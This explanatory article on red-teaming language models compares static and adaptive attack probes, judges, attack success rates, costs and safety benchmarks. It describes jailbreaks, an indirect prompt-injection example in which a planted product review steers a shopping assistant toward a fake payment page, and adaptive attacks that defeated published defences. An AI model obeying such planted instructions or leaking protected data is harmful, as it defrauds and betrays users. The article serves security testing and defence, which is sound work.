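# Static and adaptive attack probes in language-model red-teaming: what each reveals and what each costs

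## Testing a language model by attacking it

Red-teaming is the practice of testing a system by attacking it. Armies used the term first, and computer-security teams later adopted it. A language model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, is a program that generates text in reply to text. The paper *garak* (Derczynski, Galinkin and colleagues, 2024) describes red-teaming a language model as drawing out undesirable behaviour by interacting with it, usually in conversation. The people who do this, called the red team, often work for the developer. They want to find a failure before outsiders do, or to learn how often it happens.

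The US standards agency, NIST (2025), defines red-teaming more broadly, as a structured effort to find flaws in an AI system, including unforeseen behaviour. The basic unit of that effort is the probe, a test that sends the model one or more inputs to try to make it fail in a specified way. The intended failure is called the probe's goal.

By October 2024, a Microsoft red team had carried out more than 80 operations on over 100 products. In *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, team members Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025) argue that their work differs from benchmarking because a benchmark measures harms that are already defined, while a red team also looks for new ones. That fairly describes what skilled people do, but much automated red-teaming produces a score, which requires a definition of failure that a machine can apply thousands of times.

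### What counts as a failure

No universal list of failures exists, because a reply that is fine in one product can be very harmful in another. Derczynski and colleagues argue that an attack has nothing to violate unless the application's builder has set a clear policy on what it should and shouldn't do. Bullwinkel and colleagues give the example of one model used both to help with creative writing and to summarise patient records. The second use carries far more risk.

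The Microsoft team sorts failures into two broad kinds. Safety failures are harmful content, such as hate speech or encouragement of self-harm. Security failures are traditional computing problems, such as leaked data, stolen passwords and commands run by an outsider. Either kind can happen without a hostile user, and the team also imitates ordinary users who cause failures by accident.

The results also depend on exactly what the team attacks. A filter in front of a model can stop an attack that would have worked on the bare model, and a database connected to the model can add a vulnerability that the bare model doesn't have. "Target" therefore means whatever is under test, including any filters around the model.

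### Jailbreaking and prompt injection

Suppose an online shop has a chat assistant. The developer has written a system prompt, a block of instructions that precedes every conversation and that customers don't see. In it, the developer instructs the model to help with orders, accept the discount code HARVEST15 when a customer enters it, and never reveal the code.

A customer who tries to talk the assistant into revealing the discount code is attempting a jailbreak, which NIST defines as an attack by the system's own user that aims to get around restrictions on the model's output. In published tests the attacker more often wants something like help with a crime, but that too is an answer the developer has ruled out.

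Prompt injection works through text that the model reads while doing a task. Suppose a shopping assistant consults product reviews before it answers questions. A scammer posts a kettle review that tells any AI reading it to send shoppers to a fake payment page. When a shopper later asks whether the kettle is noisy, the assistant fetches the reviews, and the model reads the planted instruction. If the model follows it, the shopper may lose money despite having no part in the attack. Bullwinkel and colleagues describe the same attack on an assistant that summarises email, where the scammer only has to send the victim a message.

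According to NIST, these applications are vulnerable to prompt injection because developers feed data and instructions to the model through a single channel, so an attacker who controls some of the data can slip instructions in with it. NIST compares this to the flaw behind SQL injection, a decades-old attack on databases. In October 2025, OpenAI's head of security, Dane Stuckey, still called prompt injection an unsolved problem, in a statement that the software developer Willison reproduces in *Prompt injection* (2025).

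People often confuse prompt injection with jailbreaking. Willison (2024) complained of seeing the first term where the writer meant the second. NIST's vocabulary only partly resolves this, because it also includes "direct" prompt injection, in which the user does the injecting. The case worth keeping separate is the one NIST calls indirect, in which a third party does the injecting. It harms different people, and testing for it requires planting text in a document or web page instead of typing into the chat box.

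### Attacker, target and judge

Automated red-teaming of the kind NIST describes has three roles: an attacker model that writes the inputs, a target that replies to them, and a judge that decides whether each reply counts as a failure. The attacker and the judge can also be people, or something much simpler than a language model. For example, a file of saved prompts can serve as the attacker.

In one pass through the shop example, the goal is to make the assistant disclose the code. The attacker supplies a message from a supposed new employee who wants to check that the staff discount works. The target politely declines to share staff codes, but adds that HARVEST15 applies only to orders over $40. The judge is a one-line program that searches the reply for the string "HARVEST15". It finds the string and returns a verdict of failure.

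The refusal in the reply doesn't change that verdict. A judge that looked for apologetic phrases would have passed the same reply as safe, which is a good reason to ask how a study judged its replies before believing its numbers. But the string search would miss the code if the assistant spelled it backwards. Derczynski and colleagues built both keyword rules and trained classifiers into garak, their open-source testing toolkit, and warn that a keyword rule catches only a single known problem. A list of strings isn't enough for a goal like "an offensive reply", so the tester needs a classifier or a language model as judge, and either can err.

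One input and its reply, together with any attacker and judge calls that go with them, make up a step. Run many steps and the usual summary is the attack success rate:

attack success rate = goals on which the judge recorded at least one failure ÷ goals attempted

Attack success rate counts the attacker's successes, so a high rate is bad for the target. Say the shop has ten secrets to protect and the tester tries five different messages on each, for 50 attempts in all. The judge records six successful attempts, four on one secret and one on each of two others. Three of the ten secrets have leaked, so the attack success rate is 30%. Some studies divide by attempts instead, which gives 6 out of 50, or 12%. Both figures are correct, but they measure different things. Extra tries can raise the rate by goals (here, secrets) but never lower it, so that rate means little unless the reader knows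 how many tries each goal received.

### What a model call costs

Language models handle text in small pieces called tokens. An English token is roughly four characters, or three-quarters of a word, according to OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens*. Companies that sell access to models charge by the token, with a higher rate for output (everything the model generates) than for input (everything the customer sends, including the system prompt).

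Suppose the shop's system prompt is 600 words long, the customer's message 75 and the reply 150. By OpenAI's rule of thumb, that is about 900 input tokens and 200 output tokens. The table uses prices from November 2026. The Claude prices come from Anthropic's *Pricing*, and the GPT-6.2 Sol prices come from an OpenAI rate card for ChatGPT business customers.

| Target model | Input, per million tokens | Output, per million tokens | 1,000 replies from the shop assistant |
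|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | $0.10 | $0.50 | $0.19 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | $2 | $10 | $3.80 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $4 | $20 | $7.60 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8 | $40 | $15.20 |

A thousand replies from the most expensive model in the table cost 80 times as much as the same replies from the cheapest. Output tokens cost five times as much as input tokens for every model listed, so long replies are expensive. Reasoning models also generate hidden tokens before they answer, and OpenAI bills these as output. If GPT-6.2 Sol generated 1,000 hidden tokens for each reply, the bill for the thousand replies would rise from $3.80 to $13.80.

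Both companies discount input that they can reuse from an earlier call, and Anthropic halves its prices for requests that can wait to be processed in a batch. A tester who runs a freely downloadable model on private machines avoids these prices but still pays for hardware and electricity. Inference cost is the general name for what a tester spends on running a model, whether counted in money, computing or time.

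These sums are small for a company that tests one shop assistant once. They grow in a serious test, which covers many goals, tries each one repeatedly, and starts again whenever the developer changes the model. Reusing a saved prompt adds no writing cost, and a string search costs almost nothing to run, but using a language model as the attacker or the judge adds the cost of its calls.

### From hand-written attacks to attacker models

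Early red-teaming relied on human attackers, some of them ordinary users. In 2016 Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after users goaded it into sending racist tweets to more than 50,000 followers. Researchers later recruited people to find such failures in advance. In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) released a dataset of 38,961 attacks from Anthropic's early efforts. They also found that models trained with human feedback (people's ratings of the models' replies) became harder to attack as they grew larger. The other types of model they tried showed no such trend.

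Human labour limits how many tests a team can write and how varied they are. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) used a language model to write the tests instead. They tested a chatbot that DeepMind had built on Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). They also used Gopher as the attacker, giving it a one-line prompt to continue a list of questions to ask someone. It generated half a million questions, the chatbot answered them, and a smaller model that the team had trained to recognise offensive language judged the answers. The smaller model flagged 18,444 answers, an attack success rate of 3.7% by attempts.

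The team then used those results to improve the attacker. They tried showing it questions that had already worked, training it further on such questions, and using reinforcement learning to reward it for each offensive answer it provoked. The most aggressive version of reinforcement learning succeeded more than 40% of the time, over ten times the original rate. But 78% of its questions contained the word "invisible", because asking the chatbot what it would do if it were invisible often provoked an offensive answer. A tester who looked only at the success rate would have missed how much less varied the questions had become.

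Perez and colleagues also compared the machine's questions with ones that paid human adversaries had written for an earlier dataset. Of the human questions, 36% were themselves offensive, compared with 2.3% of the original machine-written batch. Some of the machine's inoffensive questions still drew offensive answers. The team concluded that the two approaches complement each other, and cautioned that a flawed judge could cause their automated method to miss some kinds of failure.

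From 2023, researchers published benchmarks, fixed sets of forbidden requests and attack prompts that anybody could run against any model. They also built attacker models that rewrite a prompt when the target refuses it. NIST cites Crescendo, a technique that leads the target towards a forbidden answer over several harmless-looking turns. Its inventors first did this by hand and then automated it with a language model. The 2024 garak toolkit included both approaches. Many of its probes send their prompts in a set order, which Derczynski and colleagues concede can make an audit brittle. Another probe generates new attacks from the target's replies.

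Adaptive attacks appear to test defences better than static ones. In October 2025, Milad Nasr and 13 co-authors, some of them from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most of the defences had originally been reported to hold attack success rates near zero. Attacks that could adjust to the defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. Willison took the paper's main point to be that fixed example attacks are almost useless for evaluating such defences.

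Those attackers also made many more attempts than a test with a fixed list does. According to Willison, one method allowed the attacker model 32 sessions of five rounds each. Some of the gap may come from reacting to the target and some from trying more often, so it is unclear what a tester gains by paying for an attacker that reacts. Every extra try costs money, whether or not the attacker learns from it.

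## What makes a probe static or adaptive

A probe is adaptive if at least one of its inputs depends on an earlier reply from the target in the same run. Otherwise, it is static. The distinction doesn't depend on who wrote the inputs, how many there are, or how sophisticated they look.

In symbols, let x₁ be the first input, y₁ the target's reply to it, and so on. For a static probe, the tester settles the whole list before sending anything:

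x₁, x₂, x₃, … all fixed in advance

For an adaptive probe, the attacker works out each input from the goal and everything that has happened so far:

xₜ = f(goal, x₁, y₁, …, xₜ₋₁, yₜ₋₁)

*SEMA-Auto* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives nearly the same pair of formulas but calls the second sort of attack "interactive". *Learning to Attack and Defend* (Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses the engineering terms "open loop" and "closed loop". A toaster on a timer runs open loop because it heats for two minutes whatever the bread looks like, while a thermostat runs closed loop because it adjusts the heating to the temperature it measures.

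The formula needs one qualification. A function that ignores every y also fits it, and that function describes a static probe, so f has to make real use of at least one reply. To check a given probe, take the record of a run, swap the target's replies for different ones, and work out whether the attacker would then have sent anything different. (If the attacker makes random choices, assume the same luck both times.)

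In the shop example, suppose the assistant's first reply mentions a $40 minimum and the attacker's next message asks about it. That attacker is adaptive because the next message depends on the reply. A tester who sends three prepared messages regardless of the replies is running a static probe.

Here y means everything the tester gets back, including a numerical score or a notice that a filter blocked the message. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, their study of 12 defences, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked filters that detect prompt injection and fed the filter's confidence score back to the attacker. A judge's verdict also counts, because it is based on the reply. An attacker can adapt even if it never sees the assistant's words and learns only that its last message scored 3 out of 10.

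An adaptive attacker limited to one step is no different from a static one, because its first input can't depend on a reply. A multi-turn attack can end after one step by accident. Strands Agents' *Attack strategies*, part of the manual for a toolkit from Amazon Web Services (AWS), describes a version of Crescendo, an attack that escalates gradually over several turns. By default, this version stops as soon as the target makes a tool call, meaning that the model uses connected software, for example to look up an order. If the target looks something up before every answer, each attack ends after one turn, before any escalation, but the tester would still see the result listed under Crescendo.

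### Borderline cases

A scripted conversation is static, however long it runs. Bad Likert Judge, one of the Strands strategies, sends a fixed series of messages that first give the target a role and then make requests within it. The target's replies affect its later answers, because they become part of the conversation it reads, but they don't change what the attacker sends.

Prompts that a model writes before the run are static too. One example is the set of half a million questions that Perez and colleagues generated with a one-line prompt. *Red-teaming a RAG app with the Azure AI Evaluation SDK* (Fox, 2025) describes another, a test of a demonstration chatbot for a fictional outdoor-equipment shop. Microsoft's software used a language model to write unsafe questions and disguised some of them, for instance by encoding the text. It then sent the plain and disguised versions to the chatbot.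 The questions did not depend on the chatbot's answers.

A model can even write an entire conversation in advance. In *SEMA*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained an attacker to produce every turn at once, without seeing any replies. They chose this design partly because planning is simpler when the attacker searches only through possible prompts, and not through every combination of prompts and replies. They also found that attackers which respond to the target tend to drift off the goal, since an early polite deflection can lead the next message onto a harmless topic. In their example, a conversation that starts with a request for help breaking into a computer ends in a discussion of the ethics of hacking. An attacker that doesn't see the replies can't be diverted by them, but it also can't exploit any weakness they reveal.

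Random variation is harder to classify. Suppose a tester scrambles the wording of one request at random and keeps sending new versions until one works. The replies determine only when the tester stops, because the tester could have generated every version beforehand. Sending them all would give the same attack success rate by goal, though not by attempt, and would cost more. This method is best classed as static with early stopping. SequentialBreak, another Strands strategy, works the same way but uses templates instead of random wording. It tries up to five, each from a clean start, and stops at the first that succeeds.

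Feng and colleagues use a stricter definition in *SEMA-Auto*. Their static attacker fixes both the number of turns and their content, so a probe that stops on success isn't static. This makes sense when the attack is a single continuing conversation and the judge scores only the last reply. A target that gives in may refuse again if the attacker continues, so stopping at the right time can raise the score. Stopping early can't raise the score when every attempt is a separate conversation and one success is enough.

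A recorded adaptive attack becomes static when somebody replays it. The testing toolkit garak includes TAP, an attack in which one model revises the prompts and another rates them. Running both models alongside the target takes a lot of hardware, so garak also has a probe named TAPCached, which sends saved prompts from an earlier TAP run without using either model. These prompts depend only on replies from that earlier run. TAPCached is on by default, while the full TAP probe and its simpler relative PAIR are off, so a TAP result in a default garak scan comes from a static test.

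Unlike a single prompt, a replayed conversation can stop making sense when the new target replies differently. For example, the recorded attacker may ask about the $40 minimum when the new target never mentioned one. But replay gives two targets identical inputs, which adaptive runs can't do. In *CART* (2026), a paper on adaptive red-teaming, seven models took turns as attacker and as judge, in all 49 pairings, against one target. As *CART* acknowledges, each run followed its own course, so a difference between two runs reflects both the choice of models and the later effects of feedback. To isolate the judges, the experimenters had each of them score the same stored prompts and replies. They call this a static control, but it isn't a static probe because it sends nothing to the target.

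A probe that uses a catalogue of saved prompts is adaptive if the tester changes the order partway through the run because of the replies. For example, if messages that claim to come from employees are working well against the shop assistant, the tester might move the rest of them to the front. Every prompt was written before the run and no attacker model is involved, but the choice of what to send next depends on earlier replies. The reordering affects the score only if the attempt budget runs out before the catalogue does, since a tester who sends every prompt in its own conversation gets the same total in any order. If the tester reorders the catalogue between runs instead, using last month's results, this month's run is static.

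The last case is an attacker trained on a target's replies, which is adaptive only if it also reads replies during the test. During SEMA's training, software played the attacker's planned conversations against a practice target and rewarded the attacker according to the final reply. The attacker sees no replies during the test, so it is static. In the 2026 Microsoft paper, Bullwinkel and colleagues used replies from GPT-4.1 to train both a static attacker, which writes a single prompt, and an adaptive one, which reads each reply before writing its next message.

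Nasr and colleagues updated the attacker's weights during the attack. Their attacker is adaptive even if it never sees the target's replies, because those replies change the model that writes later prompts. According to Derczynski and colleagues, garak's attack-generating probe, atkgen, uses a small, old model, GPT-2, which they trained further on conversations that had gone wrong. The attacker takes the target's latest output as input, so it is adaptive within a run. Users can also retrain it between runs on attacks that worked, which improves the next attacker but doesn't affect whether the probe counts as adaptive.

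Whether a probe counts as static or adaptive depends on where a run begins and ends. In one test of *GPT-Red* (2026), an attacker model that its developers trained against a series of target models, the attacker worked through ten tasks in sequence, carried lessons from one attempt to the next, and chose which task to try next. Someone who looked at only one task might find a single message and conclude that the probe was static, so the run has to include all ten. The experimenters repeated the exercise three times from independent starting states, and each fresh start is a reasonable boundary between runs.

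An attacker that reacts to nothing during the run is static even if it was trained against the target beforehand. For their tests on four of the best-defended models, including GPT-6 Astra, Feng and colleagues trained their own attacker and the rival trained attackers directly against each model before attacking it. A static attacker trained this way has already learned from many of the target's replies. It would be a mistake to compare it with a file of old prompts as though neither had learned from the target, or to leave the training out of its cost.

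### Three separate properties

Whether a probe is adaptive, whether a model wrote it, and whether it spans several turns are independent properties, and every combination exists. People often treat "adaptive" as if it meant one of the other two.

| Who writes the inputs | Turns per conversation | Static | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person | One | Saved prompts in a catalogue | The same prompts, with the order changing as results come in |
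| A person | Several | The Bad Likert Judge script | A human red-teamer chatting with the target |
| A model | One | The questions in Fox's test | PAIR |
| A model | Several | SEMA | Crescendo |

PAIR is the entry most likely to cause confusion. An attacker model repeatedly refines one prompt, using the judge's score for the last version. In the Strands implementation, the software resets the target before each new version, so the attacker keeps the history of all attempts while the target receives each one as a separate one-message conversation. The Strands Agents manual describes PAIR as a multi-turn conversation in one paragraph and as a series of independent single shots in another. Both descriptions are reasonable, since the first fits the attacker's history and the second fits the target's.

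*The Slow Drift of Support* (Cheng, Kang and colleagues, 2026) tested three mental-health chatbots, keeping two of the properties the same and varying the third. GPT-5.2 played 50 fictional patients, who talked to the chatbots for up to 20 turns. In the static version, the patient followed an escalation path that the researchers had generated beforehand, whatever the chatbot replied. In the adaptive version, a planner checked each reply for signs of weakening and told the patient where to push next. The judge recorded a failure when a chatbot crossed a line, such as promising that the patient would definitely be fine or agreeing to act as a therapist.

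The overall failure rates were almost identical, at 87.3% for the static conversations and 88% for the adaptive ones. But the adaptive conversations led to failure sooner, at turn 4.64 on average, compared with turn 9.21 for the static ones. Most of the chatbots eventually failed under either kind of pressure, so the totals could differ little within a 20-turn limit.

Feedback probably doesn't explain the whole difference in speed, because the two probes also differed in pace. The static path deliberately built up slowly over 20 rounds, starting with everyday worries. The researchers told the adaptive patient to escalate more aggressively each time to reach the line sooner. A faster static script might have closed some of the gap, but the experiment didn't include one.

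### Adapting to replies and adapting to a defence

Security researchers also use "adaptive" in an older sense, for an attack designed to beat a particular defence. Nasr and colleagues use this sense when they call for adaptive attackers, who change their strategy to counter a defence's design and devote substantial resources to doing so. They argue that most researchers test defences in one of two weak ways, neither of which is adaptive. Some reuse a fixed set of old malicious prompts. Others run a generic attack algorithm, such as TAP, with few resources and without adjusting it to the defence.

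TAP reads the target's replies, so a TAP run is adaptive by the definition at the start of this section but not by theirs. Neither usage is wrong, but a reader who doesn't notice that papers define the term differently will misunderstand at least one of them.

The older sense of "adaptive" comes from research on adversarial examples, which are inputs, such as images, altered slightly so that a classifier mislabels them. Researchers in that field repeatedly published defences that variants of simple, known attacks later broke. They therefore adopted a rule that cryptographers had followed since the nineteenth century, which is to assume that the attacker knows how the system works. *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (2026) shows how easily the two senses are confused. It contrasts a fixed prompt with an attacker who reads the response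 and revises the prompt, and in the next sentence cites the rule that a defence must face an attacker who knows it. An attacker can learn about a defence by reading replies, but can also read hundreds of them without finding out what the defence is.

A probe can be static even if its writer designed it for one particular defence. Early developers tried to protect their applications with short instructions that switched off some feature, and attackers soon responded with instructions that switched it back on. A single prompt of that kind, once saved, is a static probe.

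Nasr and colleagues' attack on a defence named MELON helps to separate the effect of feedback from the effect of knowing the defence. MELON runs the model twice, once on the user's real request and once on a dummy request to summarise, and raises an alarm if the model takes the same action both times. Nasr and colleagues tested two versions of a search algorithm that learned from feedback. The version with no information about MELON succeeded 76% of the time, and the version with full knowledge of its design succeeded 95% of the time, so knowing the defence added 19 percentage points.

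"Defence-aware" is a clearer name for the older sense, and it leaves "adaptive" free for probes that react to replies. The two senses also suit different purposes. Nasr and colleagues wanted to know whether a defence can hold at all, so they assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power and did not try to measure how hard each defence was to break. A tester with a fixed budget has to consider that difficulty.

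### How testing tools classify their probes

Makers of testing tools have their own categories, which only partly match the definition. NVIDIA, which maintains garak, gives the broadest description in *garak, LLM vulnerability scanner*, calling the tool's more than 190 probes a combination of "static, dynamic, and adaptive". Neither that document nor garak's *FAQ* defines the three words. The 2024 paper distinguished only probes that follow a set plan from adaptive ones. "Dynamic" may refer to probes that assemble their prompts when the scan starts, which would be static unless the assembly uses the target's replies.

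Two of garak's other features can look like adaptation but don't involve feedback. It sends each prompt several times, five by default, because a model can answer the same prompt differently each time. It can also paraphrase, translate or encode prompts before they reach the target. A reader has to look up the probe behind a particular garak result to find out whether that probe is adaptive.

Strands Agents sorts its five main strategies by whether a second model writes the attack. Crescendo, PAIR and GOAT use an attacker model, which in GOAT chooses among seven techniques at each turn. Bad Likert Judge and SequentialBreak are scripted. For these five, the division matches the one between adaptive and static, since all three attacker models also read replies or scores. The two divisions wouldn't match in general. SEMA would be grouped with the attacker-model strategies although it ignores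 every reply, and a catalogue that a simple program reorders during the run would count as scripted even though it adapts.

Microsoft's *Run AI Red Teaming Agent locally (preview)* grades attack strategies as easy, moderate or difficult by the effort and resources an attacker would need, regardless of whether they use feedback. Most of the 21 easy strategies are mechanical changes to the text, such as Morse code or reversed characters. The only moderate one, Tense, needs a language model to put the request into the past tense. The difficult strategies include Crescendo, which is adaptive. But the default difficult group contains only one strategy, a static one that puts the request into the past tense and then encodes it. A system tested only with the default groups therefore hasn't faced an adaptive attack.

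The difficulty grades do help estimate how many people could carry out an attack, but a higher failure rate on difficult attacks doesn't show that adaptive attacks work better. In Fox's test of the outdoor-shop chatbot, the weakest of three models failed on 2 of 24 easy attacks (8%), 2 of 16 moderate ones (12.5%) and 3 of 16 difficult ones (19%). None of these attacks responded to the target. The difficult ones were past-tense questions in an encoded form, and one more success among the moderate attacks would have made the moderate and difficult rates equal.

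## How a fixed catalogue runs and what its score shows

Fox's test of the outdoor-shop chatbot was a small static run, and larger runs follow the same steps. The tester chooses the goals, writes or collects prompts for each one, and fixes everything else that could affect the result, including the system prompt, the target's settings and the judge. Software can then send hundreds of prompts at once. The judge scores the replies, and the tester reports a failure rate for each category of harm.

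To choose the goals for *HarmBench*, Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) started from the acceptable-use policies of four AI companies and wrote requests that most people wouldn't want a public model to fulfil. They tried to leave out requests with common innocent uses. For example, security developers and ransomware gangs both need encryption functions, so a model that writes one hasn't clearly failed.

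### HarmBench and JailbreakBench

Mazeika and colleagues wanted to make results comparable, because earlier papers had used at least nine different evaluation set-ups. The maximum length of the target's reply, a setting those papers had overlooked, could change the attack success rate by up to 30%. *JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024) followed two months later with a smaller set of goals and a public archive of attack prompts.

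| | HarmBench | JailbreakBench |
|---|---|---|
| Goals | 510, of which 110 include an image | 100, plus 100 harmless requests on the same topics |
| Categories of harm | 7 | 10 |
| Reply length | 512 tokens | 150 tokens by default |
| Randomness in replies | None | None |
| Judge | A classifier based on Llama 2 13B, plus a matching rule for copyrighted text | Llama 3 70B with a fixed prompt |

Both benchmarks use greedy decoding (a temperature of zero), in which the target always chooses the most probable token, so the same prompt should produce the same reply.

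HarmBench is a list of goals that an attack method has to turn into prompts. The original comparison covered 18 methods. Some sent the request as written or placed it in a known jailbreak template, while others, such as PAIR and TAP, were adaptive, so a HarmBench score can come from either a static or an adaptive probe. JailbreakBench's archive includes prompts saved from PAIR runs. These are static when replayed, as are the prompts in garak's TAPCached.

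The score depends on the judge as well as the prompts. HarmBench counts a model's attempt to write malicious code as a successful attack even if the code doesn't work. Chao and colleagues compared six judges with human labels on 300 pairs of prompts and replies. The Llama 3 judge they chose agreed with the labels 90.7% of the time, HarmBench's classifier 78.3%, and a keyword rule 56%.

Researchers still use both benchmarks in 2026, but often with a different judge. HELM Safety, a public leaderboard, includes HarmBench among its five datasets. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (Stewart, Botter and colleagues, 2026) examined the leaderboard in June, when it covered 81 models and used GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B as judges. *Spectral Unforgetting* (2026), a paper on restoring abilities that a model has lost, uses only GPT-4o to judge the HarmBench replies. *Safety for Whom?* (2026), a paper on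 controlling what models refuse, uses two safety classifiers, LlamaGuard and WildGuard, to judge them.

Changing the judge can change the score a lot. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (2026) reports an unsafe rate of 97.4% for the ForbiddenQuestions benchmark under its own scoring method, but about 12% for the same prompts under JailbreakBench's. Two results labelled "HarmBench" may therefore not be comparable if different judges scored them, even if the requests were the same.

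A single total also hides differences between kinds of failure, so two models with the same total can have different weaknesses. Stewart and colleagues tried to predict which HarmBench items each model would pass. Their predictions were better when they gave each model separate scores for direct requests, requests embedded in a longer context and requests for copyrighted text than when they gave it one overall score. This is a good reason to report each category.

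### Repeating the same test

A fixed catalogue gives every target the same inputs, so a tester can compare different models, or one model before and after a change. Software developers call the before-and-after comparison regression testing, and use it to check that a change hasn't broken something that used to work. *RefusalGuard* (2026) trained models further on just 10 harmful examples, then used JailbreakBench and other prompt sets to test whether the models had become more likely to comply with harmful requests.

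Suppose the online shop adds a filter to its assistant and reruns 200 saved prompts. Failures fall from 12 to 5. The prompt-by-prompt record shows that the filter stopped nine of the old failures, but that two prompts the assistant used to withstand now cause failures. The developer would want to investigate those two, and the totals alone wouldn't reveal them.

Only 11 results changed, nine for the better and two for the worse. If the filter had no effect and each change was equally likely to go either way, a split at least this uneven would still occur about 6.5% of the time. The filter probably helped, but the evidence is weaker than a drop from 12 to 5 might suggest.

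A filter that blocks every message would score zero failures but make the product useless, so JailbreakBench also includes harmless requests. Llama 2, which looked very resistant to several of the attacks, refused more than 60% of the harmless requests.

If nobody changes the target or its filters, two runs of the same catalogue can differ only because the target samples its replies at random or because the judge gives a different verdict. Rescoring saved replies, as in the *CART* experiment, shows how much of the difference comes from the judge. Models that run on a company's servers are harder to keep unchanged between runs, since the company can update them without telling the tester.

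### What a clean result shows

Suppose the tester sends 300 prompts and the judge records no failures. Let p be the assistant's true failure rate on prompts of this kind. If the prompts are independent, the chance of a clean run is:

(1 − p)³⁰⁰

The chance of a clean run falls to 5% when the true rate p is about 0.0099, and it is lower still at higher rates. A clean run therefore gives a 95% upper bound on p of about 1%. For other sample sizes, the bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of prompts.

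A rate of 1% can still matter. If users sent a million requests of the same kind, it would mean 10,000 failures.

The bound is looser for each category than for the whole catalogue. JailbreakBench averages ten goals per category, and no failures in ten independent prompts is consistent with a true failure rate as high as 26%.

Prompts in a catalogue often aren't independent either. If the tester made the 300 prompts by putting 30 requests into ten templates, the replies to different versions of one request may tend to agree. If they always agreed, the run would contain only 30 independent results, and the upper bound would be 9.5%. This problem affects a large current catalogue from MLCommons, an industry group that publishes AI benchmarks. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) applied their attacks repeatedly to just 24 requests in each of 11 categories.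 They cite the small sample and the judge's errors as reasons for not publishing each system's results by category.

A judge that misses failures weakens the result further. In the JailbreakBench comparison, the original Llama Guard classifier missed 60.9% of successful attacks. If a judge with that miss rate found no successful attacks in 300 independent prompts, the upper bound on the true attack success rate would be about 2.5%.

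A clean result from one reply per prompt is also weak evidence of how a model will behave when a user keeps asking. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) tested Llama 2 7B, an old model, on 50 harmful requests in their original wording. In the main test, none of their three judges recorded a failure. They then collected 100 replies to each request at a common default randomness setting. This time a model judge found at least one failure on 50% of the requests, and a keyword rule did so on all of them. Some of the replies were incoherent or off the subject, and a judge that reads 100 replies has many chances to make a mistake, so even the lower figure may be too high. Repetition still matters, because if each independent attempt has a 1% chance of success, 90 attempts have about a 60% chance of producing at least one success.

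The largest gap is between the catalogue's prompts and those an attacker would choose. The 1% bound applies only to prompts drawn in the same way as the original 300. Suppose the shop assistant reveals its discount code whenever a customer writes in Welsh. Testing even a million English prompts would never expose this flaw, and an attacker needs to find it only once.

Changing a request's style can have a similar effect. In *Adversarial Humanities Benchmark*, Galisai, Cifani and colleagues (2026) took harmful requests from AILuminate, an MLCommons safety benchmark, and rewrote them in styles borrowed from the humanities. Across 31 leading models, the original requests succeeded 3.84% of the time and the rewritten ones between 36.8% and 65.0%, depending on the method. A tester could add these versions to a catalogue, but the catalogue would still contain only the variations somebody had thought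 to include.

### How a catalogue loses value

Attacks stop working as developers respond to them. Chao and colleagues tested the most popular template from a website that collected jailbreaks. It succeeded on 90% of goals against Vicuna, an open model, but on none against Llama 2, GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. They thought OpenAI had probably patched its models against such a well-known template. Another attack in the same comparison succeeded on 78% of goals against GPT-4, so the template's failure did not show that the model was safe.

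A catalogue also becomes less informative when nearly every model passes it. Stewart and colleagues found average pass rates between 92% and 94% on three of the four HELM Safety datasets that test refusals. One of the three uses the attacks that Ganguli and colleagues released in 2022. The fourth, HarmBench, still separated the models, with an average pass rate of 67%, although Stewart and colleagues counted a reply as a pass only if both judges gave it a perfect score.

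High pass rates may mean that models have become safer in general, or that they have learned these particular prompts. Models can learn test prompts that appear in their training data, a problem known as contamination, but few studies have measured this directly for safety catalogues. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) compared one collection of safety training data with three public test sets. It found overlap for 2 of 520 prompts in AdvBench, 3 of 200 in the unsafe part of XSTest, and 196 of 1,000 in BeaverTails. Nearly all the BeaverTails overlaps were exact copies. Contamination from the same training data can therefore be serious for one catalogue and negligible for another.

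Researchers can also test a finished model for memorisation. *PromptArmor* (2025) gave GPT-4.1 the beginning of each sample from AgentDojo, a prompt-injection benchmark, and compared its continuation with the real ending. Only 3.5% of the continuations were similar enough to count as memorised. This is mildly reassuring about one model and one benchmark, but it doesn't rule out training on paraphrases. Neither study measured contamination of HarmBench or JailbreakBench as a whole. Leading developers rarely publish their training data, so outsiders can't count the overlaps directly.

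Filters can learn the wording of public attacks too. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten filters on public prompts and 145 new ones. The most accurate filter, Qwen3Guard-8B, classified 91.0% of the public prompts correctly but only 33.8% of the new ones.

Young's comparison is weak evidence of contamination. The public set included about 500 harmless conversations, while filters were supposed to block almost all the new prompts. This difference probably explains most of the apparent drop from 51.1% to 24.8% for the filter LlamaGuard-3-8B. It allowed 97.3% of harmless prompts and blocked only 21.8% of harmful ones overall, so it was poor at catching attacks, old or new. Qwen3Guard's drop is harder to explain this way, because it blocked 82.0% of harmful prompts overall. But the new prompts were also subtler.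 One was a question about what protects against social engineering (tricking people into giving away access), which a sensible filter might allow. Young acknowledges that the results can't prove contamination.

The MLCommons results contain another hint that systems can learn the form of an attack. Three of the eight systems gave fewer unsafe replies to jailbreak prompts than to the same requests in plain language. They may have recognised the jailbreak and refused because of it. Maple and colleagues also suggest that the systems may have misunderstood the altered prompts or the judge may have erred.

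### When a model recognises a test

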